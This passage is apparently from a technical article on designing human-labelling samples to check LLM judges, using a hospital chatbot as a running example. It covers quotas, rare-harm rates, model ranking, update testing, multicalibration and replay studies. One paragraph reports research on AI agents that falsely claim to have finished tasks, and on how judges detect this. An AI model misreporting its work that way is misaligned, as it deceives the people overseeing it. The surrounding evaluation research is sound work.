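Asking several questions about the same replies creates a similar problem. Suppose the staff who score accuracy also score tone, and the residuals for tone have standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in the three regions. The Neyman quotas for tone alone are 212/53/35. Taking the larger quota in each region would give 212/145/39, or 396 labels. *More with Less* (Tam, 2026) criticises this shortcut in official surveys because it wastes budget and still doesn't guarantee precision in every domain.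 Calculating the quotas jointly gives 185/112/39, or 336 labels, which is enough to estimate each overall average as precisely as 300 labels allocated for that average alone.

### Severity weights

The hospital may care more about a poor reply to someone in crisis than about a poor factual answer. Suppose it counts each crisis conversation five times. It is then estimating a different average, which is 3.80 rather than 4.04 because crisis conversations score worst. The quotas become proportional to severity × W × σ, or about 77/96/128. The crisis margin narrows to 0.07, but the variance of the average without severity weighting is 36 per cent higher than under Neyman allocation.

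The hospital could use the same quotas and still report the unweighted average. It should say which average it is reporting, since a reader can't tell from the quotas.

Statistics can't supply the factor of five. Common practice often includes a severity weight that nobody discusses. For example, Meta's *Prevalence metric*, which estimates how often people see content that breaks the company's rules, assumes that impact is proportional to the number of views. The hospital's clinicians, its patients and whoever answers for harmful incidents are better placed to choose the weights than the evaluation team or the assistant's vendor. They should choose before anyone sees the results, because otherwise someone could pick weights to get the average they want. Publishing the unweighted regional averages as well lets readers apply their own weights.

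Severity matters differently when people correct the answers they read. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that answers should be ranked for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much harm they would do and what the review costs. On its benchmark, with a budget to review 20 per cent of answers, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone did nearly equally well on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

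### Estimating the rate of a rare harm

Suppose the hospital now has a log of 100,000 replies. A judge flags 1 per cent of them as harmful, and people would agree with 40 per cent of the flags. They would also find harm in 0.1 per cent of the unflagged replies. The log therefore contains 400 harmful replies among the 1,000 flagged and 99 among the 99,000 unflagged, an overall rate of 0.499 per cent. The hospital doesn't know these figures and has 500 labels to use in estimating the rate.

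The standard deviation of the human labels is 0.49 in the flagged group and 0.032 in the unflagged group. The Neyman rule allocates labels in proportion to each group's standard deviation multiplied by its share of the log, which gives 68 labels to flagged replies and 432 to unflagged ones. Although each unflagged reply is almost certainly harmless, the group is so large that a small error in its estimated rate has a large effect on the overall estimate. This design has a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, about half that of labelling 500 replies drawn at random from the whole log.

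The standard error is misleading because there is a 65 per cent chance (0.999⁴³²) that all 432 unflagged replies are harmless. The usual formula then gives that group a harm rate of zero with no uncertainty. The estimate is about 0.40 per cent, with a margin of only 0.12 points, and in these cases the 95 per cent interval contains the true rate only about 57 per cent of the time. If one of the 432 replies is harmful, the estimate jumps to about 0.63 per cent. The estimator is unbiased, but on most draws the estimate is well below or well above the true rate.

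After finding no harm, it is more honest to report an upper limit. Finding none in 432 labels of unflagged replies puts the upper limit on their harm rate at 0.69 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the estimate for flagged replies is correct, up to about 1.1 per cent of all replies in the log could be harmful. Meta also publishes only an upper limit for violations that its human reviewers seldom find. The hospital would need to label about 3,000 unflagged replies to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one harmful reply among them.

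Human error also matters more when harm is rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1 per cent of harmless unflagged replies as harmful, false alarms in that group are as common as real cases, and the estimated rate rises from about 0.50 to 0.60 per cent on average. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, make the same calculation for the language model that labels samples of content at Pinterest. Missed violations cause a much smaller relative error. It is therefore worth paying for a second reading of every reply marked harmful, since there will be few of these replies.

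Even small changes in method can alter the measured rate of a rare event, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns about its estimates of how often users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

### Collecting harmful examples

If the hospital wants examples of harm to show the vendor, all 500 labels should go to flagged replies. Reviewers will find about 200 harmful ones, compared with about 28 under the Neyman quotas.

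Those 200 examples are almost no use for estimating the harm rate. Choi and colleagues distinguish what the labels establish alone from what random sampling adds. Without assumptions about sampling, 200 harmful and 300 harmless replies are consistent with any harm rate from 0.2 to 99.7 per cent of the log. Random sampling within the flagged group narrows the range for that group, but nobody has looked at the other 99,000 replies. The examples also contain only harms that the judge can recognise. If the vendor fixes only those, the next evaluation by the same judge will make the assistant look much better than it is.

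A collection of difficult cases is still a useful test for later versions of a model, as long as nobody reads its failure rate as the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI built its mental-health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns against reading the results that way.

The judge may also be bad at ranking cases by likely harm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies AI agents that claim to have completed a task when they haven't. When people could review only the 10 per cent of runs ranked most suspicious, the best language-model judge's selection contained 13 per cent of the false claims, hardly better than a random selection. A simple classifier based on word counts found 72 per cent, and half of the runs it flagged were real cases. A pilot that compares rankings by the number of harms found in the first 50 labels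 could prevent a good deal of wasted reading.

An evaluator who wants both examples and a rate can compromise. At Pinterest, the chance of sampling an item rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. Dobi and colleagues advise increasing the influence of the risk score until the sample contains enough violations, as long as the effective sample size stays above a chosen minimum. In their simulations, precision fell sharply when the risk score had too much influence. For the hospital, a split of 250 and 250 would yield about 100 harmful replies, and the standard error of the rate would rise only from 0.16 to 0.20 points. The chance of finding no harm in the unflagged group would also rise, to 78 per cent.

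### Recent methods for rare failures

Random human audits protect an estimate from errors that LLM judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several judges with human audits of 5 to 15 per cent of the responses. In one simulation, all the judges tended to be wrong about the same 8 per cent of responses. The method's error guarantee still held because it depends on the randomised audits, not on accurate judges. The guarantee doesn't make a rare failure more likely to appear among the audited responses.

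Other methods make failures more common in the sample before anyone looks for them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the original would produce the same harm. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses its labels where failures are more frequent. With 1,024 labelled outputs per estimate, it could measure failure rates so low that direct sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures.

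Neither method can yet be used to answer the hospital's question. The first requires access to the model's weights, which a buyer rarely has, and relies on a language-model judge to recognise harm. The second used automatic tests of code to identify failures in its main benchmark. Human labels could in principle replace these checks, but people would then have to read many harmful replies that no user ever received.

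Sometimes the aim is only to show that the failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often a judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms. They then calculate how low the judge's flag rate must be for the evaluator to certify the model. Suppose the hospital's limit is 1 per cent. If the hospital knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would expect 1.4 per cent of replies to be flagged at that limit, so the observed flag rate of 1 per cent would suggest that harm is below the limit. But 500 randomly chosen labels contain only two or three harmful replies, too few to estimate reliably how often the judge catches harm. After allowing for that uncertainty, the hospital could certify the assistant only if the judge flagged less than about 0.7 per cent of replies. The assistant would therefore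 fail certification even though its true harm rate is half the limit.

### Ranking several models

Suppose the hospital is choosing among ten assistants and asks staff which of two replies they prefer. If assistant A beats B 52 per cent of the time and C 80 per cent of the time, about 2,400 comparisons with B are needed to make the margin of error as small as the two-point gap between A's win rate and 50 per cent. For C, where the gap is 30 points, seven are enough. It makes sense to look at the early results and then use most comparisons on the close contests.

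Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this kind of design in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They rank models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a score and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between the two models' scores. They divide each comparison's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair to account for unequal sampling. They also use prediction-powered inference to add a judge's predictions on a larger set of prompts.

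Sargent and colleagues tried to identify the best of ten models with 10,000 comparisons. Uniform sampling established the winner with the required confidence in 38 per cent of trials. Directing comparisons at the models still in contention raised this to 52 per cent, and adding the judge raised it to 74 per cent. They used another language model to simulate the human preferences and tuned the judge to match a separate set of these simulated preferences, so the gain might be smaller with real people.

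When 90 per cent of the comparisons went to the five apparent leaders and the analysis ignored this unequal sampling, intervals meant to have 90 per cent coverage contained the true difference for the worst-covered pair of models only 40 per cent of the time. Correcting for the unequal sampling raised coverage to 88 per cent. Using the judge's verdicts alone gave zero coverage.

An adaptive design must keep sampling a pair if the evaluator wants the usual precision for it. Suppose a pair always has a one-in-ten chance of selection. People will have judged it about 1,000 times after 10,000 comparisons and about 4,000 times after 40,000, so the error halves. If its chance of selection instead shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons so far, people will have judged it only about 200 times after 10,000 comparisons and 400 times after 40,000, so the error falls by only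 29 per cent.

Sargent and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a pair whose win probability is the same for every prompt. If the pair's chance of selection falls to zero, the error of a well-behaved estimator of the win probability can't shrink with the square root of the total number of comparisons, though it can still shrink more slowly. A judge doesn't remove this limit, because individual human preferences are partly unpredictable and someone has to check whether the judge's average is right. Human evaluation would be unnecessary if a judge reproduced every human verdict exactly.

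A good judge allows a lower minimum chance of selection. In a second simulation, Sargent and colleagues used this to compare expensive models less often while keeping roughly the same precision. Spending on the models' replies fell by 53 per cent with a judge given the true preference probabilities, by 14 per cent with one whose predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with those probabilities, and by 0.2 per cent with a useless judge.

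The evaluator should also decide which score defines the "best" model before allocating effort, because models can rank differently under average win rates and Bradley–Terry scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) derives data collection policies that give the narrowest intervals under a budget for several kinds of ranking score, including these two.

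### Deciding whether to accept an update

When the vendor offers a new version of its assistant, the hospital may only need to decide whether to adopt it. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, score each prompt 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. People label one prompt at a time and stop as soon as they can call the update an improvement, a deterioration or a change too small to matter. Prompts on which both versions give the same answer need no labels.

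Checking an ordinary statistical test after every label would produce too many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues instead treat the evidence as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the change exceeds the tolerance. Each label produces an estimate of the change, and the stake is multiplied by

1 + bet × (estimate − tolerance)

If the update isn't an improvement, the stake can't be expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. An evaluator can therefore stop at 40 without inflating the error rate. (A second test, for deterioration, accounts for the other half of a 5 per cent error limit.) The estimate from one label is

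estimate = judge's average prediction over the pool + (outcome − judge's prediction) / *r*

where *r* is the prompt's chance of being drawn relative to uniform sampling.

A rarely sampled prompt has a small *r*, so an unexpected label on it can produce a very low estimate. The bet must be small enough that no possible label would make the stake negative. Zhou and colleagues call this the "safety condition", but it concerns the size of the bet, not whether the model is safe.

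The condition matters most for prompts where the judge is confident. Suppose that on half of the prompts, the judge gives a 99 per cent probability that only the new version is right and divides the rest equally between the other two outcomes. On the other half, it gives each version a 40 per cent chance of being the only correct one. The standard deviations are 0.157 and 0.894, so Neyman allocation samples the first kind of prompt about a sixth as often as the second. If the old version were the only correct one on a prompt of the first kind, that single label would give an estimate of about −6.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bet can't exceed 0.16. Under uniform sampling, the worst estimate is −1.5 and the bet can be as large as 0.65.

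If the judge's probabilities are correct, the stake reaches 40 after roughly 59 draws with Neyman allocation but 20 with uniform sampling, even though Neyman allocation has a third less variance. The evaluator has to limit the bet on every draw to allow for a surprise that may never happen. The best design therefore samples each prompt at least in proportion to its *downside*, the furthest its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

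In simulations with 3,000 prompts, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels on average as the design of Zhou and colleagues. It could need even more with a more accurate judge. In the hardest case, the number of labels rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy increased from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent, because there were more prompts that Neyman allocation almost never sampled. Uniform sampling with the judge's correction needed only 1.16 times as many labels as the best design. It is also much simpler to run, so the extra labels will be worthwhile for many evaluators.

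Zhou and colleagues also tested the methods on archived question-answering system outputs that people had marked as right or wrong. Their design, with or without updating the judge's probabilities, needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases. Updating is worthwhile when the judge is badly overconfident, since leaving the probabilities unchanged nearly doubled the number of labels needed in simulations of that situation.

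These results apply to evaluators who may stop at any time. An evaluator who has committed to a fixed number of labels and will analyse them once at the end doesn't need to place bets, so the limit on bets is no reason to abandon Neyman allocation.

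## Experiments on how to group responses

Every quota rule takes the groups as given. The hospital grouped its replies by subject, but it could have used the judge's scores, clusters of similar texts or signs of how the assistant reached its answer. A useful grouping brings together responses with similar residuals. Few experiments have compared groupings, and most of those measured how well a judge agrees with people rather than how well a sample estimates an average human score.

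### Grouping by the judge's own output

In the 2026 conference paper *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues studied three open models that graded how relevant a document is to a search query. They used three archives from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, in which people had already graded every query-document pair on a three- or four-point scale.

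The aim was to estimate each judge's *mean absolute error*, the average size of its residuals regardless of sign, to within 0.05 of a grade with 95 per cent confidence. The procedure draws one pair at a time, choosing groups in proportion to their size, and stops when the confidence interval is narrow enough. It doesn't use Neyman quotas, so any reduction in the number of pairs needed comes from the grouping alone.

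All the candidate features came from the judge: the grade it gave, the probability it assigned to that grade, two measures of how far that probability exceeded those of other grades, and *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns low probability to its own output. Merlo and colleagues first checked how well each feature predicted whether the judge was right. The grade was the best single predictor for every judge and archive. Its measure of fit ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.03 to 0.26 for the probability assigned to the grade.

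They then measured how many human labels each grouping needed, averaged over ten runs. Grouping by the judge's grade gave three groups in the Robust archive and four in the others. For combinations of features, a clustering algorithm formed between two and eight groups.

| Archive | Judge | No groups | Grade | Grade and probability, 6 groups | Grade and perplexity, 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
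| Robust 2004 | Mistral 7B | 451 | 337 | 298 | 242 |
| Robust 2004 | Llama 8B | 1,045 | 246 | 202 | 1,042 |
| Robust 2004 | Qwen 30B | 824 | 257 | 115 | 294 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Mistral 7B | 1,016 | 794 | 787 | 1,047 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Llama 8B | 1,420 | 1,008 | 958 | 1,078 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | Qwen 30B | 1,152 | 855 | 818 | 915 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Mistral 7B | 1,171 | 639 | 642 | 1,102 |
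| Deep Learning 2020 | Llama 8B | 1,534 | 748 | 672 | 870 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | Qwen 30B | 1,175 | 642 | 580 | 750 |

Grouping by grade saved between 22 and 76 per cent of the labels. Adding the probability usually raised the saving slightly, to as much as 86 per cent. Two groups formed from grade and perplexity sometimes saved nothing, and in one case required more labels than using no groups. In those cases, the algorithm had probably split the responses mainly by perplexity, which is a weak indicator of where the judge goes wrong. Using more than about six groups brought no consistent benefit, since every group needs some labels.

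The largest savings may be unreliable. With 115 labels spread over six groups, a small group may have only a handful. If the errors on those labels happen to be equal, the group's estimated variance is zero and sampling can stop too early. Ten runs are too few to measure how often the resulting intervals contain the true value.

The best grouping also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. When Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa instead, grouping by grade reduced the number of labels needed by up to 20 per cent in the two Deep Learning archives, but increased it in Robust. For Qwen 30B, the same three groups reduced the labels needed for mean absolute error by 69 per cent but increased those needed for kappa by 59 per cent. Merlo and colleagues attribute this increase to very uneven groups, because over 85 per cent of the pairs fell into one group and their formula for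 kappa needs a substantial sample from each.

A similar mismatch can arise between estimating a judge's mean absolute error and estimating the average human score. Suppose the judge is one point too high on half of a group and one point too low on the other half. Its absolute error is always 1, so a few labels are enough to measure the mean absolute error. But the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, so estimating the group's average human score to within 0.1 points would take about 380 labels. An evaluator who wants the average score should therefore look for groups in which the judge's errors are similar in both direction and size.

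### Clusters of similar texts

*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025 NeurIPS workshop) compared random sampling with six alternatives on four datasets of human ratings (SummEval, MedVAL, MSLR and HANNA). The goal was to estimate the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts rather than disagreement between the judge and the human rater. The paper's estimate uses only the variation between texts and the leftover variation, so a constant gap between judge and human doesn't lower it.

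Cluster-based sampling did best. In active learning, the field the methods come from, this generally means grouping similar items and picking from across the groups. The alternatives included query by committee, which picks items on which several models disagree. Clustering may have done better because it kept the sample representative, whereas a sample of contested items can make a judge look less reliable than it is.

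The poster reports an improvement of up to 31 per cent when labels are few, and the abstract reports up to 41 per cent. If the 31 per cent is a reduction in the typical error of the estimate, random sampling would need about 2.1 times as many labels to match it. Both figures are best cases, so the typical gain could be much smaller.

Clusters can also show where a judge fails. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) maps agreement between people and four judges over the same two Deep Learning archives, which contain 20,646 human judgments. It gives each query-document pair a single embedding, so documents for the same query can fall into different clusters. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, groups pairs in dense regions, determines the number of clusters from the data and leaves isolated pairs unassigned.

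Disagreement was concentrated in certain clusters, often where the query asked for a definition or depended on a policy. For example, when a query asked for Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, people accepted passages about coverage of breathing machines, but the judges rejected them. The differences between GPT-4o's judgments and people's were smaller and steadier among isolated pairs than in dense clusters. An evaluator therefore can't assume that unusual responses are the ones a judge gets wrong.

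Mohtadi and Demartini measured agreement with *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of positive verdicts. Unlike kappa, it doesn't drop sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. For the hospital's dangerous doses, where kappa was 0.25, AC1 would be 0.95, but it would be 0.99 for a judge that never flagged anything. So a high AC1 in a lopsided cluster doesn't show that the judge can tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

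They flagged a query as unstable if, for at least two judges, its highest and lowest AC1 across clusters differed by at least 0.5. Two further tests could also flag a query. Small clusters can produce such differences by chance. If a judge had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with people on any document, positive and negative verdicts were equally common, and a query had five clusters of ten documents, the difference would average nearly 0.6. Requiring two judges only partly guards against this, because judges share many errors. Repeating the test on random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the pattern is noise.

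The study set no limit on labelling and used all the human labels to draw the map. Mohtadi and Demartini suggest that evaluators could later use signs such as an ambiguous query or a request for a definition to decide, without labels, where to direct human effort. Testing this would require predicting the weak clusters in a new archive and checking whether extra labels in those clusters improve the estimate.

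### Multicalibration

Searching for the single best grouping may be unnecessary, because some correction methods can use many overlapping groupings at once. A judge whose scores are probabilities is *calibrated* if people pass 80 per cent of the responses it scores 0.8, and likewise for every other score. *Multicalibration* requires this within every group on a list, even when groups overlap. For example, if the list contains medical advice and crisis conversations, people should pass 80 per cent of the replies scored 0.8 in each group.

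Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure a group's error as

error of group = sum over score levels *v* of (share of the group scored *v*) × (*v* − human average at that level)²

The correction algorithm measures the gap between the score and the human average for every combination of a group and a score level. It picks the combination with the largest value of (share of the pool) × (gap)², replaces the score there with the human average, and starts again. It stops when every group's error is within a tolerance, which is looser for small groups.

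Suppose the judge gives each of 1,000 replies a 0.8 chance that people would pass it. The list has two groups, medical advice (400 replies) and crisis conversations (200 replies), and 100 replies belong to both.

| Replies | Number | Share people pass | Initial score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical only | 300 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
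| Crisis only | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 500 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

People pass 62.5 per cent of all medical replies, so step 1 gives them that score. The crisis replies now have two score levels, and the largest remaining gap is among those scored 0.625, which are the mixed replies. Step 2 lowers these to 0.40. The purely medical replies are still scored too low, so step 3 corrects them, and step 4 corrects the purely crisis replies. Nobody had listed the mixed replies as a group, but the algorithm found their low pass rate because step 1 gave them a different score from other crisis replies. The 500 replies in neither group keep the wrong score.

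Each step reduces the mean-squared error of the individual scores by the value that the algorithm used to pick it, so the process can't continue forever. In practice, the human averages are estimates. If the hospital had labelled 100 of these replies, about ten would be mixed, and the standard error of their pass rate would be about 0.15. With a long list of groups, the algorithm can therefore fit noise, so an evaluator should test the corrected scores on separate labels. Even with perfect data, adding a group can make the scores less accurate, because the algorithm always makes the largest available correction first and may merge responses it should have kept separate.

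### Correcting judge biases

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to judges that choose between two responses. It treats a known bias as an error on a group of comparisons. For example, a judge that favours long responses will overstate the chance that people prefer the first response whenever that response is longer. The paper also covers *position bias*, a preference for whichever response comes first or second, and *family bias*, a preference for models related to the judge. The groups overlap because all three biases can affect the same comparison.

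The paper's method, CaLLM, uses a multicalibration program, MCGrad, to search for patterns in the errors without needing a list of these groups. MCGrad's inputs are the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two responses' embeddings differ. This is more elaborate than the step-by-step algorithm above but has the same aim.

The experiments used five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons, with an open model from Meta as the judge. CaLLM reduced the largest error among the groups for each bias by a median of 64 per cent for position, 60 per cent for length and 46 per cent for family. It had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. That comparison favours CaLLM because two of the main rival methods use no human labels, but in all 14 combinations CaLLM also beat methods that use labels to fit one overall correction.

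Telling the program which comparisons belonged to the known bias groups reduced the error for length by another 32 per cent on average, and by almost half in PKU, the largest dataset. The error for family bias changed little, and with a different judge or embedding model, naming the groups occasionally increased an error slightly. It seems sensible to list the biases one suspects and let the program look for others.

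The corrected judge also agreed with people more often, by 4.6 percentage points on average. In PKU, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent. But the experiment fitted each correction to four fifths of the dataset, which meant about 59,000 labelled comparisons for PKU and only about 570 for MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, CaLLM was only as accurate as the best rival, and its largest position error was 13.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent in PKU. Part of that difference arises because the measure is noisier in small datasets. Still, an evaluator with 300 labels should expect results closer to MT-Bench's.

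### Topic against reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues compared two kinds of overlapping group. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks and then estimate the probability that each answer was right. They used multicalibration to correct those probabilities.

The topic groups came from a Gaussian mixture model fitted to embeddings of the questions. Each question belonged to every topic for which its membership probability was at least that topic's average. On the MMLU benchmark, this produced 39 groups, and 38 per cent of the questions belonged to more than one. The reasoning groups came from the *chain of thought*, the working a model writes before its answer. Another language model answered ten questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible or corrected an earlier claim.

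The table gives the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, on responses not used to fit the corrections. Lower scores are better. The last column shows a separate test in which the model predicted whether people had marked a response unsafe.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA | BeaverTails (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
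| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 | 0.166 |
| One correction for all responses | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 | – |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Both kinds | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 | 0.106 |

On the four question-answering benchmarks, a single correction with no groups accounted for 65 to 86 per cent of the total improvement. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15 per cent. Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone on three of the four benchmarks.

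The reason is that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a topic. For example, among computer-security answers that the topic-corrected predictor gave a 70 to 80 per cent probability of being right, 74.7 per cent were right, so the scores looked accurate. But only half were right when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6 per cent of the others. This comparison included only 87 answers.

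The outcomes in those four benchmarks come from answer keys, not human labels. On BeaverTails, which uses human verdicts, topic groups did better than reasoning groups. Adding five questions about safety reasoning brought the reasoning groups level with the topic groups. With both kinds of group used together, the added questions lowered the score from 0.106 to 0.102 but raised the correction's largest error in any one topic from 0.062 to 0.106. The evidence for preferring reasoning groups is therefore weaker for the judgments that an evaluator would pay people to make. A buyer may also be unable to see the assistant's reasoning.

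Corrections fitted to one benchmark can increase error on another. Topic corrections fitted to MMLU raised the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.468, whereas reasoning corrections lowered it to 0.245. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups improved the result in all twelve transfers between benchmarks. Signs of uncertainty may keep their meaning across pools better than subjects do. However, no transferred correction did as well as one fitted to the target benchmark.

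### From corrected scores to quotas

CaLLM and the reliability predictors correct scores using a set of labelled examples. They do not select which responses people should label next, so a lower Brier score is not evidence that human labelling effort is better allocated.

When labels are pass/fail, an accurate probability of passing, p, gives the residual standard deviation that Neyman allocation needs, √(p(1 − p)). An evaluator could label a random pilot sample, use it to multicalibrate the judge, and allocate the remaining labels using the corrected scores. The final estimate should use new labels, or pilot labels held back from the fitting, because the corrected scores will match the labels used to fit them too closely.

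In the example with 1,000 replies, the uncorrected judge scores every reply 0.8, so the rule would sample them all at the same rate. After the four corrections, it would sample the mixed replies at about 1.6 times the rate of the purely crisis ones. This would reduce the variance of the overall average by only about 3 per cent compared with proportional quotas, even if the corrections had no noise. Neither paper tests such a combination. The example suggests that most of the benefit of good groups comes from correcting the scores, and little from the quotas.

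### Soft groups against hard groups

No published experiment appears to directly compare soft with hard groups for allocating human labels. Fedorova and colleagues come close. They start with soft memberships from a mixture model, but turn these into yes-or-no memberships before using them. Their results show that overlapping groups can improve scores, but not whether the original weights would have done better or whether assigning each question to its most likely topic would have done as well.

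A replay experiment could settle the question. It would need an archive in which people had scored every response and recorded all the regions to which it belonged. The experimenter would fit one mixture model to the embeddings and use it in two ways, assigning each response to its most likely group or keeping the weights. Because groups affect both the sampling rates and the correction of the judge's scores, there should be four designs:

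| | Hard correction | Soft correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard sampling rates** | Hard groups throughout | Weights in the correction only |
| **Soft sampling rates** | Weights in the sampling only | Soft groups throughout |

All four would use the same pilot size, total budget (including pilot labels) and method of drawing responses. Uniform sampling with the judge's correction would be a baseline, and random groups of the same sizes would show how much any grouping achieves by chance. The experimenter would compare mean-squared error and coverage for the overall average and for each region, at budgets of perhaps 100, 300 and 1,000 labels.

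The experiment would need many repetitions because the effect may be small. In the hospital example, soft sampling rates reduced the variance of the overall average by only 0.5 to 2 per cent. Measuring a difference in mean-squared error to within one percentage point takes about 150,000 independent replays of each design, which is practical because the labels already exist. But more replays can't make up for having only one archive. The test should include several archives with different shares of mixed responses, including some where the judge scores too high in one region and too low in a neighbouring one. Soft groups should have their greatest advantage in that last kind of archive, so if they perform no better there, we have little reason to expect them to do so elsewhere.

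The two Deep Learning archives could support a first version of the experiment without new human scores, since they already contain full sets of human grades and researchers have released several judges' verdicts on them. People would still have to tag the regions before the experiment could test regional averages. Search passages also differ from a chatbot's replies, so the hospital would want the result repeated on conversations.

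## Replay experiments on quotas

Researchers have tested hard groups far more thoroughly than soft ones, usually by sorting responses into *bins* with similar judge scores. An evaluator can replay archived labels to measure how much the bins, unequal quotas and correcting the judge each improve precision.

### StratPPI

Later replays build on StratPPI, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024. It sorts the pool by the judge's score, splits it into ten bins of equal size and corrects the judge separately in each. The quotas are either proportional or *score-based*, meaning they depend on the judge's confidence. With score-based quotas and yes-or-no labels, a bin with scores near 0.5 gets five times as many labels as one with scores near 0.99.

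Fisch and colleagues replayed three archives 1,000 times each. The first held 2,727 machine-written summaries that people had checked against the source document. The second held 1,000 answers from a question-answering system that must cite a supporting document. The third, included to show that the method works outside language, held 16,743 images of galaxies that people had classified as spiral or not.

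Ordinary PPI narrowed the confidence interval by about 10 per cent for the summaries, 20 per cent for the answers and 25 per cent for the galaxies, compared with using human labels alone. StratPPI narrowed it by up to 20, 30 and 35 per cent respectively. Narrowing an interval by 30 per cent with human labels alone would take about twice as many labels. Fisch and colleagues also report that 300 labels on the summaries, used with a judge, gave about the same precision as 600 labels without one. That would require an interval 29 per cent narrower, which doesn't quite match the reported maximum of 20 per cent for the summaries.

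Score-based quotas contributed about 10 percentage points of the narrowing for galaxies and less for the two text archives. They did worse on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. The judge's confidence there was its average verdict over ten runs, which poorly predicted how often people would agree, so the quotas became too extreme. The bins still helped, but the benefit of the quotas shrank as the number of labels grew.

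These replays compared StratPPI only with human labels alone and with ordinary PPI, neither of which used bins. The results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the bins and how much from correcting the judge within each bin. Separating the two would need another baseline that averages the human labels in the same ten bins without using the judge.

### Bins and corrections overlap

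Liu and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. They used three archives that record which of two replies people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). They estimated one average from each archive. From Chatbot Arena, they also estimated the difference between GPT-4's results against Claude and its results against GPT-3.5. Two open models, from Mistral and Qwen, judged every pair in both orders. Combining the four quantities with the two judges gave eight configurations.

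Their fourth archive is AttributedQA, the source of Fisch and colleagues' question-answering data. Its 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions, and people marked whether the cited document supported each answer. An automatic scorer, AutoAIS, had already estimated the probability that each answer was supported.

The main experiments used human labels for a quarter of each pool, or 250 per question-answering system. Liu and colleagues compared every method with a simple reference design. It divides each natural group, such as a task category, into ten bins by the judge's score, samples the bins in proportion to their size and takes the weighted average of the human labels. The estimate does not use the judge's scores directly, so *b*, the strength of the correction, is zero.

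Adding score bins to the natural groups cut the MSE by 7 to 38 per cent in the preference configurations and by 32 to 66 per cent for the question-answering systems, which were tested with 50 labels each. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the responses, so it came from the information in the scores.

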